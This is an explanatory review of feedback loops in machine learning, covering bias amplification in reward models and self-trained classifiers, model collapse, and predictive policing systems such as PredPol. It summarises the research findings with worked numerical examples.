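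RM-Bench tests for style bias, so GRAM-R²'s higher score on it is also mild evidence that this bias isn't growing. Wolf and colleagues' gold score is less informative about style bias because it combines length, style and quality in one number.

Driss and colleagues found that choosing training data can introduce a length bias. They tested methods that estimate how much each comparison helps a reward model and keep only the most helpful. When two of these methods kept a small share of the data, the remaining comparisons mostly favoured longer responses, and the test loss rose sharply. The researchers suggest that the reward model had learned to use length as a shortcut. This happened in one round of selection, and repeating it in a loop could strengthen the bias each time.

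A bias towards agreeing with the user may be harder to detect. Someone who asks a chatbot to confirm a false belief may choose the response that confirms it, and that person's test labels would have the same bias. Detecting it would require labels from someone who had checked the facts.

### Preference labels from other AI models

A reward model trained on another model's labels isn't simply repeating its own errors, but it can still learn the other model's. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score responses both alongside the alternatives and one at a time, with a correct reference answer to consult. They kept only the pairs that both methods ranked in the same order. They then trained one reward model on 50,000 of these pairs and another on the same number of human-ranked pairs from MM-RLHF.

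Training on the AI-written labels gave better overall accuracy than training on the human labels, 77.5% against 71.2%. On the benchmark from the MM-RLHF project, however, the reward model trained on human labels scored 94.7%, and the one trained on AI-written labels scored 77.1%. The researchers argue that reward models trained on the MM-RLHF data learn to prefer the writing style of stronger models, because those models often wrote the winning responses. The high score could reflect that shortcut, or the reward model may have learned what those annotators wanted. New annotators judging responses with matched styles could help settle the question.

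Driss and colleagues had the AI model Gemini 3 Flash relabel 155,577 pairs that Arena users had already compared. A reward model trained on 45,000 human labels had a lower test loss than one trained on 110,000 Gemini labels, and training on both sets was no better than training on the human labels alone.

The combination worked best once the researchers gave each comparison its own weight. Their method calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the trained model's loss on a small set of trusted comparisons, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In another test, on science, maths and coding questions, weighting the human labels cut the test loss from 0.663 to 0.557. The unweighted model had done little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693.

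Driss and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, this approach can overcome labelling errors that follow a rule. In their example, the training labels are right for half the cases and slightly wrong for the rest. With enough training data, a small trusted set is sufficient to select good examples, and the error falls to zero. But training on everything and then fine-tuning on the trusted set leaves a permanent error. The proof assumes that the method can find the best selection and that enough correct labels exist.

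The result also depends on who labelled the trusted set. If they all preferred short answers, the method would tend to give more weight to comparisons that favour short answers, whether a person or an AI model had labelled those comparisons.

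## Datasets that mix human and model labels

Training data from the web contains labels from both people and earlier models, and developers often can't tell which are which. For example, a photo site might let users write their own tags or accept tags that a model suggests. A new model trained on the site's photos then learns from both. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied how much a bias can grow when model outputs become training data. They note that Google researchers had already started watermarking the company's machine translations because they worried the translation system was training on its own output.

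### How far a bias can grow

In Taori and Hashimoto's model, a developer starts with only human-labelled examples. In each round, the developer adds *m* new human-labelled examples and *k* examples labelled by the current model, then trains a new model on everything collected so far. New cases and new human labels keep arriving, whereas self-training usually draws on a fixed pool of examples.

The researchers measure bias as a single number, such as the share of hospital photos tagged "nurse", and compare the model's number with the one in the original human labels. They call a training method consistently calibrated, with error *δ*, if the model's number is on average within *δ* of the number in its training data. This has to hold for any labels on the same kind of photo, because the labels change from round to round. The definition covers only this number, so individual labels can still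 be wrong. For example, a model that tags 50 doctors as nurses and 50 nurses as doctors makes 100 mistakes without changing the share of photos tagged "nurse".

If the condition holds, the model's bias can never differ from that of the original human labels by more than

*δ* × (*m* + *k*)/*m*

however many rounds there are. To see why, suppose that *δ* is 2 percentage points, that models supply 80% of each round's labels, and that the developer trains only on the latest round. The first model overshoots the human share of nurses by up to 2 points. In the next round, 80% of the labels overshoot by 2 points and the rest by none, so the data overshoots by 1.6 points and the model trained on it by up to 3.6. The model after that overshoots by up to 4.9 points, and the total approaches 10. Keeping the old data slows this growth but leaves the limit the same. If models supplied only half the labels,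 the limit would be 4 points.

With 80% model labels and a *δ* of 20 points, the bound is 100 points. A share can't change by more than 100 points anyway, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible change.

The bound also assumes that *δ* doesn't increase as the dataset grows, and that new cases and human labels follow the same pattern as the original ones. The bound measures distance from the human labels, which may be wrong. A perfectly calibrated classifier would therefore neither reduce nor increase the fraud team's mistake about forwarding addresses.

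### Picking the likeliest label

Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photos of female healthcare workers in which nothing shows whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse, and 67% of the women are nurses. A model that always picks the most likely label will tag every photo "nurse". This achieves the best possible accuracy, 67%, but raises the share of photos labeled "nurse" from 67% to 100%. If such a model supplies 80% of the new labels, about 93% of all new labels will be "nurse".

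A model that samples its labels would instead tag each photo "nurse" with a probability of two-thirds. This keeps the share of nurses at 67%, so there is no bias to amplify, but the model would be right only 56% of the time. Someone who wants a single photo tagged is better off with the most likely label, even though it distorts the next dataset more.

Some classifiers that pick the most likely label still behave as if they were sampling labels. This can happen when a classifier fits its training labels perfectly, including the unusual ones. A new photo may then get the label of whichever training photos it happens to resemble, and about a third of those are labeled "doctor". Researchers have conjectured that this is common, and experiments support it for some image classifiers, but nobody has shown that it holds for language models.

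Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, explain that settings that make a language model's word choices less random remove rare cases from the text it generates, and so from the training data of the next model trained on that text.

### Tests on images and text

Taori and Hashimoto first tested an image classifier on a dataset in which half the pictures were dogs. They started with 50,000 labelled images and added 5,000 a round for 90 rounds. When models supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of images classified as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy also rose, by 1.6 points, because the dataset grew tenfold. When models supplied half the new labels, the bias grew by 0.3 points and accuracy by 2.4. A developer who checked only accuracy would have seen steady improvement in both cases.

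The bias stayed well below the theoretical limit, probably because the calibration error shrank as the dataset grew. When the researchers trained every model on a random sample of 50,000 of the available images, the bias grew more and came closer to the limit.

The next test used imSitu, a collection of photos with labels for the activity and the people involved. In the activities examined, 60% to 80% of the human labels were female, with an average of 70%. The first model, trained only on human labels, predicted "female" for 90% of these photos. After 16 rounds with 80% model labels, the figure was 97%. For activities with mostly male labels, the predictions became more male.

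Most of the increase, 20 of the 27 points, happened before any model labels entered the data. Using more human labels didn't help much, since the final figure was still 95% when people supplied half of each round's labels. When a training method amplifies a bias this strongly, fixing the method would do more good than adding human labels.

The third experiment had GPT-2, a small language model, complete sentences from the web, so the "labels" were generated text. The researchers compared nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the likelier candidates, with beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence as a whole. They counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetition, because repetitive outputs tended to contain many of them. After 13 rounds with 80% model-written completions, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling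 and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

The increase with beam search exceeded the theoretical limit. The researchers had calculated this limit from the first model's error, but the theory requires an error that holds for any training labels, which beam search does not guarantee. Any developer who measured *δ* once and relied on the result would face the same problem.

Bias can also grow in a direction that looks like an improvement. About 23% of the human-written completions were toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's. The rate stayed at 14.5% with sampling but fell to 11.5% with beam search, further from the human rate.

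To make beam search behave more like sampling, the researchers trained GPT-2 for five times as long, until it nearly memorised its training text. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but the model became far worse at predicting new text, and 25% of its five-token sequences also appeared in the training data, up from 11%.

### When people adapt to the model

The bound assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, which may not hold if people know how the model judges them. Xie and Zhang studied a similar mixture of labels in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024), in settings such as college admissions. Applicants learn what last year's classifier rewarded and improve those parts of their applications. The college then adds the classifier's labels for these applicants to its training data, along with a few human labels.

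In the researchers' illustration, two of the four people in the training data are qualified. Four applicants then adapt, and the classifier labels all of them qualified, although one isn't. Adding those four labels and two new human labels, one of them positive, to the training data raises the share labelled qualified from 50% to 70%. The next classifier is more lenient, so the following year's applicants can get in more easily.

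Xie and Zhang prove that a college's acceptance rate rises every year if its admissions classifier fits its training data perfectly. If human labels are scarce enough, the college eventually accepts everyone, whether or not those labels are biased. On several datasets, acceptance rates approached 100% with one human label for every 20 model labels. The share of applicants who are actually qualified can fall at the same time.

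### Model collapse

Model collapse is a progressive loss of quality in models trained on the output of earlier models, but papers measure it against different baselines. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model's error with the error it would have had if trained on the same amount of natural data. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) count a model as collapsed only if it ends up worse than it started.

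Most of this research concerns generated data, such as images or passages of text. In Taori and Hashimoto's image experiments, the models being retrained supplied only labels. This difference matters for rare cases because a mislabeled photo of an unusual activity stays in the dataset, where someone can still correct its label. If models generate the photos too, the activity can disappear from the dataset.

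Collapse depends heavily on what happens to old data. Suppose each generation of a model estimates an average from 1,000 numbers. The first generation uses real data, and each later one uses numbers that the previous model generated around its own estimate, with the same spread as the real data. If each new batch replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount to the expected squared error, so by the tenth generation it is ten times what it was in the first.

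If the batches accumulate, the second makes up half of the data, so its sampling error has half the effect and adds a quarter of the original squared error. The third batch adds a ninth, the fourth a sixteenth, and so on, so the total never exceeds 1.65 times the original. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove a limit of twice the original error when the model also has to estimate the spread. But without new real data, the error never falls below its starting level. By Yi and colleagues' definition, this still counts as collapse, although it is much milder than the collapse replacement can cause.

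### How much new real data is enough

Turgeman and Tirer also studied what happens when each new batch contains some real data that the developer can't tell apart from the generated data. They assume that the data is Gaussian and that all of it accumulates. Any fixed share of real data above zero is then enough for the model to reach the right answer eventually. The share can even shrink towards zero if it does so very slowly.

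The error can take a very long time to shrink. The table shows how much the dataset must grow, after many rounds, to halve the squared error in the estimated average.

| Generated share of each new batch | Growth in data needed |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 80% | 5.7 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10<sup>15</sup> times |

If less than half of the data is generated, the error falls at the same rate as with real data alone, though from a higher level. If 99% is generated, the error falls so slowly that the guarantee has no practical value. When the researchers trained an image generator the same way, image quality improved on its starting level in every run that included new real images. However, when a large share of the images was generated, quality stopped improving after a while, which the theory doesn't predict.

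Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, prove that a fixed share of real data is also enough for a much wider range of models and data. The learning speed they guarantee is limited by either the share of real data or how fast the model learns from real data alone, whichever limits it more. They also trained a small language model for 50 rounds on text from Wikipedia and its own output. With no real text, the model's output lost almost all its variety, and its predictions of new Wikipedia text got steadily worse. With 10% real text in each round, its output stayed varied and its predictions kept improving.

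*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) also used 10% fresh data in each round, but its models' output kept drifting further from the real distribution. One likely reason is that each round combined fresh data only with the current model's samples. Wang and colleagues instead kept training the same language model, so earlier real text could still influence it. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) adds that truncation, one of four sources of error in training and sampling these models, is enough alone to cause drift. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further.

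Overall measures can also miss a collapse. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on pictures of clothing and accessories, with a fixed amount of fresh real data each round. They also randomly altered some of the generated images before reusing them. After six rounds, a classifier still counted more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The classifier was also counting distorted versions of other items as bags, which offset the loss.

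All these results treat the real data as the standard. Wang and colleagues prove that if the new real data has a constant bias, the models converge to the biased distribution. Fresh data from the same fraud team would therefore make the payments company's system settle on the team's mistakes. If the bias in the new data shrinks over time, the models can still recover, but the guaranteed rate of recovery can be no faster than the rate at which the bias shrinks.

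### Filtering with a verifier

Developers often have a verifier, either a person or another model, filter generated data before they train on it. Yi and colleagues studied this process using theory about a simple linear model and experiments with images and news summaries.

Repeated filtering can provably move a model towards the verifier's estimate. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11 and the first model's estimate is 14. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate, the model's estimate goes to 12.5, then 11.75, and approaches 11. Its error falls from 4 towards 1. Had the first model estimated 10.2, its error would have risen from 0.2 towards 1. A stricter verifier only makes the model approach 11 faster.

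In the image experiment, the researchers trained a generator on only 500 handwritten digits. For 40 rounds, they kept the 10% of its images that a verifier rated most realistic and retrained the generator on those. Its score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. Without filtering, the images deteriorated badly. But the best verifier had also been trained on 60,000 real digits, so the process partly transferred information from those digits to the generator. With weaker verifiers, the improvement stopped early or reversed.

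For news summaries, the verifier compared every generated summary with a human-written one and kept the 12.5% that were closest. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while a model trained without filtering barely changed. If the payments company instead had only its fraud team to approve or reject a classifier's labels, repeated filtering would probably bring the classifier closer to the team's rule about forwarding addresses.

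### Labels that remove variables

*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) finds that repeatedly training a model on its own labels first removes noise and then gradually erases the real pattern, so the error falls before it rises. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) identifies an earlier point at which the pattern can disappear.

When a dataset has thousands of variables, analysts often start by screening them, which means keeping only those most closely related to the labels. Suppose the payments company records 4,000 variables for each account and keeps 50. If its first classifier gives little weight to shared phone numbers, the labels it produces will be only weakly related to them, and the company may drop phone numbers when it screens with those labels. Even if the company later gets correct labels for every account, a classifier limited to the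 remaining 50 variables can't use phone numbers to find fraud.

Zhang and Chen calculate how fast this happens when each generation learns only from the previous one's labels. In their simplest case, the variables are unrelated to one another and there are fewer training examples than variables. With 50 examples and 100 variables, each generation keeps on average half of the true relationship between the variables and the labels, so about 0.1% is left after ten generations. The screening step eventually does no better than choosing variables at random. If three of the 100 variables matter and the analyst keeps 20, the chance of keeping all three is then about 0.7%.

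The researchers also tested three screening methods on a dataset with 71 observations and measurements of 4,088 genes. Over successive generations, all three methods chose fewer of the variables they would have chosen with the real labels. Predictions got worse even when the researchers trained the final model on real labels, so the choice of variables alone caused part of the decline.

They then compared two remedies. One kept real labels for half the examples in each generation, and the other accumulated the data from all generations. Both generally kept more of the right variables than replacement did. When the final model was also trained on the recursive labels, accumulation gave the smallest losses with all three screening methods.

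Neither mixing in real labels nor accumulating data is certain to work. With a fixed number of examples, chance variation can still hide a relevant variable even if half the labels are real. Accumulation reduces chance variation, but when variables are related, the model-made labels can cause an irrelevant variable to rank above a relevant one.

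## Predictive policing: when predictions decide where data is collected

Police who use predictive software patrol the places where it forecasts crime. An offence that nobody reports is recorded only if an officer sees it. If officers find more crime in those places because they are looking there, and their findings go into the next forecast, the software's forecasts affect which crimes enter its data.

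### How PredPol ranks a city

PredPol, a company founded in 2012, became one of the largest American sellers of predictive policing software. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, reports that almost sixty US cities used it by 2015. The program divides a city into squares 500 feet wide, called boxes, and estimates the crime risk in each one for every shift. Officers receive a map of the riskiest boxes and patrol them between calls. In the city Jabri studied, each district had 24 of these high-risk boxes per shift.

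The formula comes from earthquake research, where one shock makes others nearby more likely. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested it with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. It estimates the rate of crime in box *n* at time *t* as

*λ*<sub>n</sub>(*t*) = *μ*<sub>n</sub> + Σ *θω* *e*<sup>−*ω*(*t* − *t*<sub>i</sub>)</sup>

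Here *μ*<sub>n</sub> is the box's background rate, and the sum runs over earlier crimes in the box, at times *t*<sub>i</sub>. Each crime immediately raises the rate by *θω*, and the increase then fades at a speed set by *ω*. Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.05 crimes a day, with *θ* at 0.3 and *ω* at 0.1. A burglary raises the rate to 0.08. After a week, about half of the increase has gone and the rate is 0.065.

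The program uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, which the company has presented as a protection against racial bias. But *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) points out that the formula uses recorded incidents, so it predicts where people will report or discover crime. If the data includes drug offences, an offence that an officer noticed while passing raises a box's rate as much as one that a resident phoned in.

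### Drug records in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because they could estimate drug use from a national health survey instead of police data. They combined the survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents matching the city's demographics.

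Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. The algorithm only reproduced a pattern already in the records, so this result didn't require a feedback loop.

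The researchers then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. They fed the extra crimes into the next day's forecast, which created a feedback loop. Compared with the run without extra crimes, the algorithm predicted a growing share of crime in the boxes it was already targeting. The assumed 20% increase limits the loop, because a box that the algorithm targets every day ends up with only 1.2 times its original records.

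PredPol objected that it doesn't use arrests, drug offences or traffic citations (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021, *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*). In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum told critics that the Oakland data included crime reports that had not led to an arrest, and that reports can be unrepresentative too. Lum also argued that the feedback loop doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates, because adding crimes only where patrols go skews the records even if they start out as a fair sample.

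That argument is sound, but the size of the distortion depends on how many records come from patrols. Officers discover most drug possession themselves, whereas a burglary usually enters the records because the victim calls.

### Two areas and an urn

Ensign and colleagues studied the loop with a much simpler model. A precinct has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, marked with the area where it happened. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, patrols the area marked on it and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, he adds another ball with the same mark. Crimes in the other area add no balls that day because the officer isn't there to find them.

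Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to either area, and the urn starts with 30 balls for A and 10 for B. The officer goes to A on about 75% of days and so makes about 75% of the discoveries there. A's share of the balls therefore tends to stay near 75%, although the areas are identical and the right share is 50%.

Ensign and colleagues use an existing theorem to show that the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With 30 and 10, the share averages 75% and usually lands between about 60% and 87%. With one ball each, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The officer could patrol for decades without learning that the areas have the same crime rate.

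Now suppose the chance of finding a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B. If the urn starts evenly split, B supplies 11 of every 21 new balls, or 52.4%, which matches its share of the crime. Once B has 52.4% of the balls in the urn, the officer visits B more often, and B's share of new balls rises to 54.8%. B's share of new balls is always higher than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps rising towards 100%. The paper proves that B eventually gets all the patrols from any starting mix with at least one ball for each area.

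B's takeover can be very slow. If the urn starts with 10 balls for each area and neither gets more than its expected share of discoveries, B's share reaches 60% only after about 37 years of daily patrols. Over any realistic period, the starting records and early luck would matter more than the one-point difference in crime. The takeover is faster when the crime rates differ more, or when the system drops old records so that each new discovery counts for more.

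The researchers also ran the urn with the Oakland drug data. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, which started with 609 and 379 balls and had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days. The same happened when they replaced the second area with one that had only 7 recorded incidents, although the first area should then have received 61.0%.

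These figures describe the urn. Ensign and colleagues also simulated a year of PredPol itself 300 times. Its patrol shares varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the correct rates, but it didn't consistently send every patrol to one area.

### Adding calls from residents

Residents can report crimes in an area that no officer visits. To include these reports, the model weights discovered incidents by *w*<sub>d</sub> and reported incidents by *w*<sub>r</sub>, where *w*<sub>d</sub> + *w*<sub>r</sub> = 1. It assumes that both kinds of incident occur at the true crime rate.

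Suppose the rates are 10% in A and 20% in B, and both weights are 0.5. A has a third of the crime and should get a third of the patrols. If A's actual share of patrols is *x*, the average weight of new records each day is

A: 0.5 × 0.1*x* + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 + 0.05*x*

B: 0.5 × 0.2(1 − *x*) + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2 − 0.1*x*

The split stops changing when A's share of the new records equals its share of patrols, *x*, so *x* = (0.05 + 0.05*x*)/(0.25 − 0.05*x*). This simplifies to *x*² − 4*x* + 1 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is 2 − √3, or 26.8%. The calls prevent B from getting all the patrols, but A still gets less than its 33.3% share of the crime.

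For any pair of different rates, the paper gives the long-run share as

*x* = (1 + *κ*)/2 − √[((1 + *κ*)/2)² − *λ*\**κ*]

where *λ*\* is A's correct share and *κ* is the total weight of reports from both areas, divided by the weighted difference between their discovery rates. In the example, *λ*\* is 1/3 and *κ* is 0.15/0.05, or 3. The table applies the formula to the same two areas with other weights.

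| Weight on discovered incidents | Patrols to A (correct share: 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% |
| 25% | 31.0% |
| 50% | 26.8% |
| 75% | 18.4% |
| 90% | 8.9% |
| 100% | 0% |

Any weight on reports also stops the starting records from determining the long-run split. For the two Oakland areas with the most incidents, equal weights give the first 59.9% of patrols, only about 3 percentage points too many. If calls from the public supply most of the data, runaway feedback may therefore be a smaller problem than unrepresentative calls. However, the simulated PredPol did worse than the formula and still seemed prone to runaway feedback when it received many reports.

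### Discarding some of what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues' repair discards discovered incidents in proportion to patrol presence. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, the system ignores 90% of the crimes that officers find in A and 10% of those they find in B. A's records therefore grow at 0.9 (its share of patrols) × 0.1 (the share of discoveries kept) = 0.09 times its crime rate, and B's grow at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 times its own. The new records then reflect the ratio of crime in the two areas, however patrols are split.

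The method has the same purpose as inverse-probability weighting, but it discards incidents instead of reweighting them. This wastes data when patrols are very uneven. With patrols split 99 to 1 and equal crime rates, the system would keep only about 2% of discoveries. Like weighting, it can't recover information about an area that officers never visit.

Resident reports don't need the same treatment because patrols don't produce them. The repair keeps them all, and to make up for the missing discoveries in the area without an officer, it gives full weight to reports from that area. With these changes, the urn settled near the correct shares in the Oakland tests. PredPol's forecasts remained noisy but varied around the right values. A police department could use the repair without access to the software's code, since it changes only the input data.

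The proof assumes a simplified setting with two areas, one officer, constant crime rates, and patrols that don't deter crime. The officer goes to an area at random, with probability proportional to its recorded incidents, whereas PredPol sends officers to the highest-ranked boxes. The system keeps only a count of incidents. The model also treats splitting patrols in proportion to each area's share of crime as ideal, though a city might prefer to send more officers where crime is more serious.

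The repair's most important assumption is that officers and residents record crime at its true rate in both areas. Suppose A and B have the same amount of crime, but officers in A stop more people and so find twice as much of it per visit. The repair corrects for how often officers visit A but not for how many people they stop there, so if discoveries are the only data, A ends up with two-thirds of the patrols instead of half. The researchers acknowledge that the repair may not work when recording rates differ in this way.

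### Crimes that victims don't report

Police departments that use only victims' reports avoid the loop in the urn model, but the reports may still be a biased sample. Akpinar and colleagues cite a US national survey which found that victims reported 63% of robberies, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults to police in 2018. If reporting also varies between neighbourhoods, the software will send patrols to the wrong places. For example, a district with 1,000 crimes and a 15% reporting rate produces 150 reports, while one with 600 crimes and a 30% rate produces 180.

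To measure this effect, the researchers simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey of about 10,000 people for the victimisation and reporting rates in each of the city's 19 urban districts. They generated artificial crimes to match the victimisation rates, then deleted some at random so that the share left matched the share that victims reported. They trained an aftershock model like PredPol's on the remaining crimes and compared it with a simple moving average of past counts.

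In a simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, predicted hot spots moved from districts with high crime and low reporting to districts where victims reported more, including some with only medium crime. Both models had this problem, so a different forecasting method would probably not have fixed it. The aftershock model had it despite an unusual advantage, since a model of the same type had generated the crimes. The simulation didn't include patrols that discover crime, so the errors came from unequal reporting alone.

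The direction of reporting bias is hard to guess. A study that Akpinar and colleagues cite found the highest reporting rate, 44%, for assaults in which both the victim and the offender were Black, although one might expect victims in Black neighbourhoods to report less. The rate for other racial pairings was between 25% and 33%.

Correcting the records would require reporting rates for each neighbourhood, and few cities have them. The US survey covers about 95,000 households but publishes reporting rates only for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) instead looks for areas whose reporting patterns differ from those of otherwise similar areas. This could help a city decide where to investigate, but the paper warns that an unusual pattern doesn't prove that crimes are missing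 from the records.

### The Los Angeles field trial

Outsiders have rarely been able to test these systems in real use. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigated PredPol, attributed the lack of independent reviews to companies' refusal to publish their raw data. The best-known field evidence comes from researchers with links to PredPol. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined arrests during the Los Angeles trial, which ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013.

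Each day, an algorithm and a police analyst separately chose 20 boxes on a map of a division. Officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing which source had produced it. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which police mostly record after calls from the public.

The racial and ethnic mix of people arrested didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions or inside the boxes, but the number of arrests inside the boxes changed.

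| Division | Arrests, analyst's boxes | Arrests, algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Arrests roughly doubled in the algorithm's boxes, but so did reported crime, because the algorithm chose places where more crime happened. Arrests per crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell in Foothill. Total arrests in each division didn't rise significantly.

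The trial is good evidence against a large, immediate change in who gets arrested, but weaker evidence against a smaller one, because few arrests happened inside the boxes. In Southwest, for instance, 70% of the people arrested in the analyst's boxes were Black, compared with 76% in the algorithm's. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the data can't rule out a real one of the same size.

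Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops, searches or brief detentions, which are far more common than arrests. Los Angeles police made about 1.5 million contacts with the public in an average year, and only 1.6% ended in arrest. The researchers thought it unlikely that these other contacts had increased without affecting arrests, but they couldn't check. The comparison also can't show whether arrests were already biased. If the analysts' maps and the algorithm's maps led to equally unfair arrests, the trial would show no difference between them.

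The trial also did not test for a feedback loop. The two maps alternated at random within the same divisions, so a gradual distortion of the records could have affected days with either map. Detecting that distortion would require a longer comparison between these divisions and similar ones that never used the software.

### When patrols prevent crime

The urn model assumes that patrols can only add records, but a visible patrol may also prevent crimes that would otherwise have been recorded. In a trial in Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots that received extra patrols, according to Akpinar and colleagues. Officers made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols, so the patrols could have added little to the data. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) explains that the researchers chose the hot spots using only serious violent offences,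 such as homicide and robbery, because extra patrols might generate reports of victimless crimes and cause the same areas to be chosen again.

Jabri's study examines ordinary use of PredPol in an American jurisdiction of more than a million people that shared its data on condition of anonymity. In November 2019, the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used in their forecasts, which changed the boxes that officers saw. The software kept calculating the old boxes but didn't show them to anyone. Jabri could therefore compare boxes patrolled before the change with similar boxes that would have been patrolled afterwards without it.

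The patrols prevented about 3 serious property and violent crimes per 1,000 boxes, and Jabri found no sign that the crimes had moved nearby. Jabri found weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents increased, probably because officers have more discretion over whom to stop. Racial disparities in arrests widened for serious violent crime because arrests of White people fell, and for traffic incidents apparently because arrests of Black people rose.

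Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime. If patrols prevent car thefts, a box will have fewer recorded thefts, its predicted risk will fall, and officers will go elsewhere. If patrols uncover traffic offences and the software counts them, the box's predicted risk will rise. The forecasts in this jurisdiction didn't use traffic incidents, so the extra traffic records couldn't lead to more patrols. Leaving out offences that officers find themselves can therefore prevent a feedback loop, but the patrols can still increase racial disparities.

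### Compared with ordinary hot-spot maps

Police departments that reject predictive software still have to decide where to patrol, and many use maps of recent crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in Baltimore. The city began using predictive policing around 2018 without a prior independent evaluation, and the researchers say its police now use more AI tools than before.

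The simulation covered 300 days of patrols and used real crime records. It compared PredPol's formula with hot-spot maps based on the past month or the past year of crime. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime, so two officers had a 75% chance and three had 87.5%. Detected crimes were added to the next day's data. The eight scenarios had either 40 or 400 officers, included or excluded reports from residents, and covered either all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

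Hot-spot maps also produced feedback and bias. Over the whole period, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. In six, it had the smallest racial gap, which the study measured by comparing each neighbourhood's share of police with its share of crime. But PredPol became less even across neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios, while the one-month map did so in six and the one-year map in three. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six scenarios.

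PredPol was therefore fairer on average over 300 days, but it might not remain so, and some of its advantages were very small. When the researchers varied the share of crimes that residents report, PredPol distributed police only about 0.3% more evenly on average than the one-year map did. The one-year map's slower growth in bias held up in these extra tests. PredPol's faster growth in inequality between neighbourhoods mostly held up, but the ranking of how quickly racial bias grew did not.

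The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes were in the data. With aggravated assaults, PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods over time. With all crimes, they shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios, and the places most often over-policed included the mostly White neighbourhoods of Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still received more policing on average in most simulations. A racial gap could therefore shrink for a while as patrols moved from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's, then grow again in the opposite direction. An auditor who checked the system while the gap was shrinking would have concluded that it was improving.

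Semsar and colleagues recommend testing a system with local data before using it and auditing it regularly afterwards. Their simulation left out deterrence. It also assumed that residents report 40% of crimes in every neighbourhood, which excluded the problem that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá. Finally, it treated Baltimore's crime records as a complete list of crimes. If police had already recorded too many offences in a Black neighbourhood, a method that sent patrols there in proportion to those records would have counted as fair.

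## When acting on a prediction changes the recorded outcome

Police patrols affect which crimes are recorded. Doctors who act on a prediction can change the outcome itself, and the hospital may then train its next model on that outcome. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) study this effect in *Actions Have Consequences*. It is known as outcome performativity, meaning that an outcome depends partly on the prediction. It can also occur in lending, where a firm may go bankrupt because a lender predicted bankruptcy and refused it a loan.

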